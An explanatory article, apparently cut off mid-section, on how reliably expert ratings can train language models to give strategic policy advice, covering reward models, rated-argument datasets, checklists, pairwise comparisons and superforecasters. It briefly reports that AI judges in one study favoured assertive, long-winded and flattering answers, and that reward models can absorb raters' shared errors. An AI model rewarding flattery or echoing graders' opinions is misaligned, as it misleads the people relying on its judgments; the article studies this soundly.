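# How reliable are expert ratings for training AI to give strategic advice?

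## Why strategic advice is graded by people

Strategic advice is a recommendation, with reasons, on a consequential choice where nobody will ever see how the other options would have turned out. Governments ask for it before they change a law, and companies before a merger. Many people now also ask for it from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and several groups of researchers want to train these models to give it well. Training requires a score for each answer the model produces. A program can score arithmetic, but developers have little except expert judgment for scoring advice, so the quality of the model's advice depends on the quality of the experts' ratings.

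### A memo that no later event can settle

A hypothetical legislator must vote on a bill that would forbid companies from releasing an advanced AI model until a government agency approves it. She asks an AI system for advice and receives a two-page memo recommending that she vote for the bill. The memo gives three reasons: a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies, competition pushes companies to release early, and an agency with its own testers might find dangerous abilities that a company missed or played down. It also lists the costs, including delay, expense for small firms, and the risk that the agency fails to hire anyone able to do the testing. Experts then rate the memo from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

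Advice to vote for a bill is right if things turn out better when the bill passes than when it fails, by the standards the legislator cares about. We can only observe one of those outcomes. Medical researchers have the same problem with each patient, so they give a drug to a random half of a large group and compare the averages of the two halves. A legislator can't do this with one country and one vote. Other countries offer some comparison, but those that pass such a law differ in many ways from those that don't, and a model released in only one country may soon be used everywhere.

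*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts this kind of question into four levels, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first covers what will happen if a trend continues, and the second covers what a familiar action will cause. Data can often answer both. The third covers what would happen under a different, untried action, and the fourth calls for a new model of the whole situation. The memo belongs on the third level. Csaszar and his colleagues write about firms, and they expect AI to enter strategy first where people can measure its performance, even if the reasoning there is shallow, because organisations delegate decisions based on a record they can verify. A firm can at least track its profits, but a release-approval law has no similar running measure of success.

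Time makes matters worse. The agency would need years to hire staff and write rules, and by then companies would be releasing models quite unlike those the memo was about. Then there is luck. Suppose (the figures are invented) that without the law the chance of a serious AI accident within ten years is 10%, and that an observer thinks it equally likely that the law would halve this chance and that it would do nothing. The bill passes and ten quiet years follow. The observer's confidence that the law works should rise from 50% to

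$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

An accident would have lowered it to $0.05/(0.05+0.10)$, or 33%, which is still far from conclusive. In the most likely case, the observer learns almost nothing from waiting a decade.

For some choices, waiting to see the outcome is also dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discusses tasks on which nobody can safely learn from outcomes. The discussion concerns alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, but it also applies to strategic advice. For example, a legislature that let companies release everything to see whether a disaster followed would be exposing the public to that risk.

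Some of the memo's claims can be checked against events. If it forecasts that at least one large developer will postpone a release within two years of the law, anyone can check that two years later. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same distinction between two tools it proposes. An AI forecaster can learn from its record because its predictions can be scored once the outcomes are known. An AI that writes scenarios about 2030 has no such record before 2030. Its developers can test it on past events, look for contradictions or compare it with expert judgment, but Forethought concedes that none of this fully separates real insight from a coherent story. Similarly, scoring the memo's forecasts would leave its main claim, that passing the bill is better than rejecting it, unscored.

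### Training with an automatic check

Unlike strategic advice, some tasks have a *verifiable reward*, a training score that comes from an automatic check. For example, a developer gives the model a programming problem and a set of tests. The model writes many solutions, a computer runs the tests, and each solution earns, say, 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Proofs written in a formal language work the same way, with a proof checker in place of the tests. No person has to read the solutions, so the cycle can run millions of times.

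AI has progressed fastest where results are easy to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes AI agents used inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. This pattern fits the idea that a lack of feedback limits progress, but doesn't prove it, because strategy may also be harder for other reasons.

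The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts intellectual work by how people can evaluate it. Some work is judged only by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, people can check their opinions against experiments and mathematics, and he thinks humanity has a good record of telling strong work from weak. In conceptual research, his name for much of philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they don't learn the answer afterwards. A true answer may well exist, but it isn't available when someone has to judge the work. Einstein's relativity was not conceptual research in this sense, despite its deep concepts, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. The memo is conceptual research, and Carlsmith regards the human record of judging such work as fairly weak.

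### Training from human ratings

When no program can score an answer, developers can ask people to score it. For memos like the one above, the process would run as follows.

1. A language model writes many memos on many policy questions, often several on the same question.
2. Raters, the people who score or compare the memos, read them. Each rating or preference that enters the training data is a *label*.
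3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the labels from the text. With ratings from 1 to 5, this training shrinks the gap between the predicted and the actual rating. With comparisons, the reward model gives each memo a number $r$, and the developer fits those numbers so that the formula below matches the choices raters made.
4. The first model writes new memos, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring memos more probable.

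The usual formula for comparisons gives the probability that a rater prefers memo A to memo B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour, because the reward model has learned only from memos like those the raters saw.

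Training uses a reward model because experts are too slow to make every judgment themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short critique of a short text. At ten minutes each, 100,000 ratings would take one person more than eight working years, and a policy memo takes longer to read. The reward model therefore has to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand expert labels, in place of all the judgments the training needs. Any mistake the experts share can pass into the reward model and from there into the adviser.

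Developers have other options, and Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, thinks people overstate the difficulty. He points out in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that AI systems have also improved at parts of programming that no test captures, such as elegance and ease of maintenance. For strategy, he suggests checking forecasts, playing strategy games, looking for inconsistencies and having the AI predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. These checks are useful, but the last one still relies on expert judgment as its standard, and skill at a game with fixed rules may not indicate skill at advising on a bill. UK AISI describes a method that trains a model to give answers that predict one another and do not contradict one another. This could help with advice whose results come late, but the answers could be consistent and still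 wrong. Replacing the human rater with an AI doesn't remove the problem either, because somebody has to check whether the AI rates well, and the obvious way to do that is to compare its ratings with human ones.

### Who wants AI advisers, and why

Much of the interest in AI strategic advice comes from people worried about the arrival of very powerful AI. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues that safety will fall behind if AI systems do more and more of the work of making AI more capable while slow and scarce humans do all the work of keeping it safe. He therefore wants AI to work on safety too. His list of uses includes forecasting risks, designing regulation and export controls, and helping decision-makers choose more wisely by their own standards.

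Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which its author calls tentative, argues that faster change may leave people dependent on AI advice to understand events, and that those who rely on it most may gain the most power. In one of its test cases, which is similar to the release-approval memo, a legislative aide asks which of a dozen health bills a senator should put first, given that she wants bills that can pass and that voters at home will like. The author wants the AI to answer that question and then openly mention, as a separate matter, a pandemic-preparedness bill that fits those aims poorly but could matter enormously. A rater who thinks an adviser should keep to the question would mark this down. Raters can therefore disagree about what good advice includes, even before they consider whether it is correct.

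Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) make the case for working on judgment in particular in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index is a set of tests by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic. They define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions, such as how to govern AI, where evidence is limited and there is no practical way to verify an answer, so people must rely heavily on argument. Current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, they write, so models tend to be worse at these tasks. They want AI to be able to help people reason about the dangers of AI before it can do dangerous things, because otherwise the help would come too late.

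UK AISI's researchers take the same need seriously but are much warier of the remedy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to have AI agents carry out alignment research. They separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. They argue that on other fuzzy tasks, where people make systematic errors, a human rater's approval does not show that the work is correct. They doubt that choosing and training better judges would be enough.

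They write about safety research, but the same distinction applies to different judgments about the memo. It is easy to judge whether the memo is clearly written. It is harder to judge whether it answers the strongest objection, though an informed reader can make a fair attempt, and Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as a forceful objection while disagreeing about the big questions. The hardest judgment is whether the legislator should vote for the bill. A single rating from 1 to 5 combines all three judgments.

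### Four raters who agree and are wrong

The reliability of ratings is easy to confuse with their validity. *Reliability* is how much ratings of the same item agree across raters or occasions. *Validity* is how well ratings measure the intended quality.

Suppose four specialists in AI policy rate the memo for the soundness of its reasoning. The memo's main argument for the bill is that the agency should test each model before release, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. But the bill covers only models that companies sell, so a company can offer its model as a free download without approval. The specialists remember earlier proposals that covered free downloads, assume this bill does too, and don't read it. All four give the memo a 5. They are wrong despite agreeing completely, because the memo's main argument relies on a power the bill doesn't give the agency. A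 reader who had checked the bill's definitions might have given the memo a 2.

A little notation shows why more raters of the same kind would not help. Write the rating that rater $j$ gives to memo $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is the memo's real quality, $b_i$ is an error that all the raters share, and $e_{ij}$ is an error peculiar to one rater. Averaging over many raters shrinks the individual errors towards zero if they are independent. It leaves the shared error untouched. In the example $q$ is 2, $b$ is 3 and the individual errors are all zero, so forty more specialists with the same memories would add forty more fives. A measure of agreement picks up only the individual errors.

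Agreement between experts still matters. If one expert rates a memo 1 and another rates it 5, and neither can explain the difference, a single rating carries little information about the memo, however qualified the experts are. Low reliability therefore limits the validity of the ratings, although experts can also agree closely and still misjudge a memo's quality.

Whole fields can be in the position of the four specialists. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and a survey of them would have shown excellent agreement. They had to give it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A policy field has far fewer experiments of that kind, so a shared mistake about release approval could last much longer.

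### What matters about the raters

Researchers have seldom studied how experts grade policy advice, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as medicine, peer review and intelligence analysis. A central question is whether experts reward sound reasoning or conclusions that they already hold or that their field commonly accepts. A specialist who has argued for release approval for years may give a memo recommending it a high score because it is well reasoned or because they agree with it, and the score alone doesn't show which. A model trained on such scores could learn to repeat its graders' opinions.

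Subject experts and superforecasters have different strengths as graders. A subject expert has professional knowledge of the field the advice concerns, here AI policy, and is more likely to know that definitions in such bills often leave gaps. A superforecaster is selected for a record of accurate probability forecasts, and is usually a generalist with less invested in any one policy. Few policy specialists can show this kind of evidence of good judgment. However, the record comes from questions with known outcomes, and the memo's central claim will never be checked against one.

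## What to ask experts to rate

An expert who reads the release-approval memo could judge its recommendation, the memo as a whole, each of its arguments, or whether it contains specific points. Experts agree far more about some of these than others, and they tend to agree most on the questions that least directly address what the legislator wants to know. A developer also has to choose between asking experts for scores and asking them which of two memos is better.

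### The recommendation or the whole memo

The legislator wants to know how to vote, but when experts are asked whether the memo recommends the right vote, their answers mostly reflect their own views of release approval. A model trained on those answers would learn to repeat those views. The question is still worth asking separately, because a developer who knows each expert's view of the bill can look for its influence on the other scores.

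A rating of the whole memo covers the reasoning as well and can reflect how the parts fit together, but it is slow and fairly unreliable. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two pieces at random.

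A single score for a whole text can also hide serious faults. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for AI answers with the errors people found in them, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall score only slightly. Asking for a separate accuracy score did not fully solve this. When people rated an answer that the same model had written for a different question, they rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also marked it down for factual accuracy, though it had no reason to be less accurate. Their low opinion of the answer had affected a score that was supposed to be separate. In the same way, a rater who dislikes the memo's recommendation might mark down its facts.

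### Rating single arguments

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), on the idea that people can judge an argument more easily than the conclusion it supports. Their example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare. Nobody can establish whether the theory is true, but an informed reader can see that the objection "utilitarianism breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite" is sensible in general and nearly irrelevant to someone who defended the theory only for a finite world. A reader must know what the defence says to judge this, so LMCA always pairs a critique with the text it criticises, which Cooper and colleagues call the position.

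They admit that this idea is hard to justify in theory, and rely on much the same observation about philosophers as Carlsmith does, adding that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. A second idea is that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. The only evidence for this is that people normally do reach conclusions this way. This second idea is the weaker one for strategic advice, because a legislator with ten accurately rated arguments, five on each side, still has to weigh them against each other.

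The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects that include ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique, which correctly places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, received 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

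Few critiques of policy advice are as clear-cut as these. Consider an invented critique of the release-approval memo, which makes the point that the four specialists missed:

> The memo's main reason for the bill is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the bill covers only models that companies sell. A company could offer its model as a free download without approval, so the bill would not stop the releases that are hardest to undo.

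LMCA raters follow a *rubric*, written criteria that explain what to score and what each score means. It has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the memo's case would fall if the claims under attack were false | 0.7 | The memo's points about competition and outside testing still apply to models that companies sell |
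| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.9 | The bill's definition supports it, though some companies may sell downloadable copies |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true | 1.0 | It describes the bill and the memo accurately |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell exactly what it argues | 1.0 | It has one plausible reading |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | 0.0 | Every sentence is needed |
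| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1.0 | It discusses only the gap in coverage |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.65 | The rater starts from 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and adds a little for a point that is easy to miss |

The product of strength and centrality estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose the memo raised the legislator's confidence in voting for the bill from 50% to 80%. A critique that refutes 63% of the memo's case should remove 63% of that 30-point rise and leave her at about 61%.

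Multiplying the two scores also removes a disagreement that has little to do with the critique's quality. A second rater might read the critique as attacking the broader claim that the bill would prevent dangerous releases. The memo's whole case depends on that claim, so this rater gives a centrality of 1.0. But the critique refutes it only in part, so the rater gives a strength of 0.63. The two raters differ by about 0.3 on both dimensions, although they agree on how much damage the critique does. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to settle the separate scores and compared only the products.

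Several of the rubric's rules make it harder to reward a familiar conclusion. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so "most economists oppose licensing" would score zero. A critique also scores low if its point is "priced in", meaning anyone who held the position would already know it. "Approval would delay useful products" is priced in, because the memo lists delay among the drawbacks. An opponent of the bill who follows these rules can't score every objection to it highly. The rules also let a critique keep its score if it finds a loophole in a specific proposal, even one that is easy to close. The memo recommends this bill as written, so the critique above keeps its score although a one-line amendment would answer it.

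### How closely LMCA's raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested how much raters agreed on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23, all without seeing one another's scores. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores, spending 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and some further time in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a consideration about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

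The measure of distance between two sets of scores for a critique is

$$d = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference on that dimension. Identical scores give 0 and the largest possible distance is 1. (If the human rater found a critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count.) The table gives average distances from the mean of the raters' final scores, with GPT-5, the best AI model in the paper, for comparison.

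| | Critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' first scores | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters' final scores | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

The raters' scores were fairly close before they talked and closer afterwards. The final figures somewhat overstate their agreement, because the mean includes each rater's own scores and the raters were no longer independent after eight hours of arguing. Some of the improvement didn't need discussion. Emery Cooper, the main rater, checked most of her scores a second time before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She also had AI ratings to consult, but they seemed to help much less than rechecking did.

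Most large disagreements came from different readings of the texts, or from different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, all but three shrank to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one of the three, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was over a critique of the claim that a lack of money does not limit freedom. The critique's argument was that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The strength of that argument depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

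The last case is the closest to policy advice. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether a supporter of the plan would already have taken that right into account. Much of the debate over release approval is similar, because both sides know that approval restricts companies' freedom but differ in how much they care about it.

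Raters closely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which directly supports the main idea. A developer would hope for the same from raters who disagree about the bill. But this is a single critique, and the raters were colleagues who had discussed it before they agreed. A proper test would need many such cases, with scores collected before the raters discuss them.

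### Whose judgment LMCA records

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and all six are close colleagues or belong to the same small research community. Having one main rater keeps the standard consistent across critiques but makes it hard to separate the quality of an argument from Cooper's opinion of it. The test of 52 critiques helps reveal errors peculiar to her, but not errors the whole group shares, such as a habit of finding certain thought experiments persuasive. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

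The problem is common in this kind of data. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of rated arguments and found that their creators often give little information about the raters, and that the raters lacked social diversity, which can bias both the datasets and the models trained on them. LMCA at least describes its raters. Before relying on the method for policy memos, a developer should repeat the agreement test with people from different employers, including both supporters and opponents of the policy.

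Cooper and colleagues described a larger release in August 2026, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. For this release, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a score equal to the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The creators estimated from agreement between raters that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain errors. This ceiling describes how well a judge could predict these particular raters, so the limits of the rater pool also apply to it.

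In the 2025 paper, AI models were still worse than Cooper's colleague Oesterheld at predicting her scores. On the 209 critiques that both rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The suggested explanation is that models learn such reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, and that the skill did not carry over.

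Models have improved since then. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory and a test of whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent (it should never consider "A and B" more likely than "A"). On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the creators loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling within about a year.

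The same group also uses LMCA to grade new arguments. They give a model the rubric and a few rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a new one. They report that the model's ratings are fairly accurate. A developer could grade critiques of policy memos this way, or train a dedicated judge on the ratings.

### Checklists written by experts

The most common alternative is to have experts write criteria in advance for what a good answer to each question must contain. A person or an AI model then checks the answer against each criterion. HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, made this approach prominent. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries and covered 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer should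 avoid.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into training scores. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They trained a small language model on about 20,000 medical questions, using another model to check its answers against the criteria. On HealthBench, the model trained with their best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings from an AI judge. HealthBench uses checklists, which gives a model trained on checklists some advantage. But the method also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7%, which suggests the model learned more than how to satisfy checklists.

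In the same study, a generic checklist, with the same items for every question ("contains correct information", "is concise"), did worse than checklists written for each question. A language model wrote most of those from reference answers, which made them more effective. In a smaller experiment, training on checklists the model wrote this way led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from checklists by physicians. The score fell to 32.0% when the model had no reference answers, and a plain rating gave 23.9%. The release-approval memo has no accepted reference answer, so an expert would have to supply the content of its checklist.

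Newer rubrics come closer to strategic advice. *ProfBench* (2025) includes consulting and finance, and 62.9% of its criteria concern reasoning, mostly whether it is logical and correct. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. Some tasks are requests for advice on a real decision, such as whether to go to court or arbitration, or which market to enter. Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% as valid. Agreement was much lower when two experts judged whether answers met the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So experts can accept a criterion such as "explains the main risk clearly" and still disagree about whether a given answer meets it.

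Agreement can be far higher. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three experts independently checked every criterion against the source material and wrote a reason for each verdict. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, probably largely because the criteria were narrow and a reader could check them against a document. A reader could check "States that the bill covers only models that companies sell" this way, but not "Gives proper weight to the cost of delay."

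In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 verdicts by physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The rate was 28.0% when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%. Experts can apparently agree on whether an answer handled an open question well, which is encouraging for strategic advice. The higher rate for ambiguous or incomplete conversations also suggests giving raters the full text of the bill along with the memo. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remained unexplained.

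A checklist can test whether a memo covers the points an expert thought of beforehand, but it is much worse at weighing those points against each other. Suppose (the items are invented) that the checklist for the memo has one essential item, describing the bill's coverage correctly, with a weight of 1.0. Three important items have a weight of 0.7 each: discussing whether the agency can hire testers, estimating the delay, and comparing the bill with voluntary testing. An optional item about foreign laws has a weight of 0.3. A memo that gets the coverage wrong and does everything else scores 2.4 out of 3.4, or 71%, even if its main argument depends on the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the AI judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall rating than when fixed weights were added up. A judge can then treat one failure as fatal, but doing so takes the judgment that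 the checklist was meant to replace.

The person who writes the list also matters more than any single rater. If the four specialists had listed "explains that the agency will test free downloads" as an essential item, every rater would have applied it consistently and marked down each memo that described the bill correctly. A fixed list also gives no credit for a good argument that its author never considered, though originality may be the main reason to want an AI adviser. Checklists are therefore best for facts, coverage and known errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, notes a similar use even in mathematics, where criteria can penalise faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

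### Scores or comparisons

An absolute score indicates whether a memo is good, while a comparison indicates only which of two memos is better. But comparisons avoid the problem that one expert's 4 may be another's 3. The cleanest evidence on the difference comes from a study of art, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts scored 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and measured agreement among the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. Paintings have no factual errors for an expert to miss, so the result is better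 evidence of how consistent raters would be on policy memos than of whether they would be right.

Comparisons take a lot of expert time. Ranking 50 paintings involved 612 pairs, half of those possible. Experts needed an hour or more for each comparison in *GDPval*, so at that rate, doing the same for 50 memos would take one expert about 15 working weeks. Short arguments take less time to compare but still need many judgments. *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020 (Webis-ArgQuality-20)* (2020) used 42,000 comparisons to score 1,271 arguments, or about 33 for each, whereas LMCA has fewer than two ratings per critique.

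The format may also change what people pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for the same AI answers shown one at a time and in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers suspect that people notice different qualities when they can see a rival answer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons drew AI judges towards assertive, long-winded and flattering answers, even when told to assess something else, while absolute scores held steady. In *MENLO* (2025), however, AI judges gave more reliable scores when they saw two answers side by side with a detailed rubric. Human experts may react differently, but a developer could test whether they too prefer the more confident of two equally sound memos.

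Another risk of comparing strategic advice is that experts can simply pick the side they agree with, for example when one memo supports a bill and the other opposes it. If both memos make the same recommendation, experts have to choose on some other basis, ideally the reasoning. However, those comparisons can't show which recommendation is better supported.

Scores are still necessary because the better of two memos may still be bad. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods. They used comparisons to rank the paintings and set the scale with paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on. Experts rating memos could agree on a few reference memos, including one that deserves a 2 and one that deserves a 4, and compare each new memo with those. This takes a few comparisons per memo instead of dozens, and the scores mean roughly the same thing across experts.

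## Choosing raters: subject experts or superforecasters

A developer who needs raters for the release-approval memo can choose people who know AI policy or people who have predicted events well. Studies comparing the two groups as forecasters have produced less clear results than the fame of superforecasters suggests. Researchers have barely compared them as graders of advice, so the choice depends largely on how far forecasting skill carries over to grading.

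### Credentials and scored forecasts

Researchers who need subject experts for a study usually rely on the same signals that universities, employers and journals use to select them. For a large forecasting tournament in 2022, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. This process can identify people who know a field and whose colleagues respect their work, but it gives little evidence of how often their judgments turn out right.

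Experts seldom supply that evidence themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A prominent expert has little to gain from giving a number and may lose standing if it looks wrong afterwards.

Superforecasters have given numbers many times, and researchers have scored them. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is $q$ expects a score of

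$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. It recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project gave the name to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them in teams together. They became more accurate the next year, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now requires at least 100 forecasts on its public site before it considers someone, as it explains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

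The project's questions were about events such as foreign elections, protests and changes in the price of gold, usually within a year or two. A good record on them is evidence of careful judgment about near-term events with clear outcomes, but it doesn't show that a person knows anything about AI or can tell a good policy argument from a bad one.

### The claim that superforecasters beat experts

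Much of the distrust of expert forecasts goes back to Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outsiders. Experts who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, which suggests that raters with strong commitments to a theory may be less reliable.

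Tetlock didn't compare his experts with superforecasters, because nobody had identified any yet. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the research consultancy Arb, therefore excluded his book and looked for direct comparisons, but found few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, unpublished at the time, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

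For years, people have cited a much bigger number, claiming that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The figure comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions. The analysts bet on outcomes in a prediction market, and the prices served as forecasts. The study compared these with about twenty methods of combining forecasts from Good Judgment Project volunteers, and the best method beat the analysts' market by about 30%.

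That method used thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters, and a representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. The method also did a lot of work on the raw forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. One common formula for this last step is

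$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

which turns 70% into 84% when $a = 2$. This makes sense if people with different information all lean the same way, because together they know more than any one of them. The analysts' forecasts got no such treatment. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

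The comparison may not have tested experts on their own subjects. One commenter on Arb's review noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence for combining many judgments and weighting them by past accuracy, but weak evidence for preferring one kind of person over another.

### A tournament on threats to humanity

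The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the groups on questions much closer to the memo. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the forecasts of other teams. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and the organisers paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates voted most useful.

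The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

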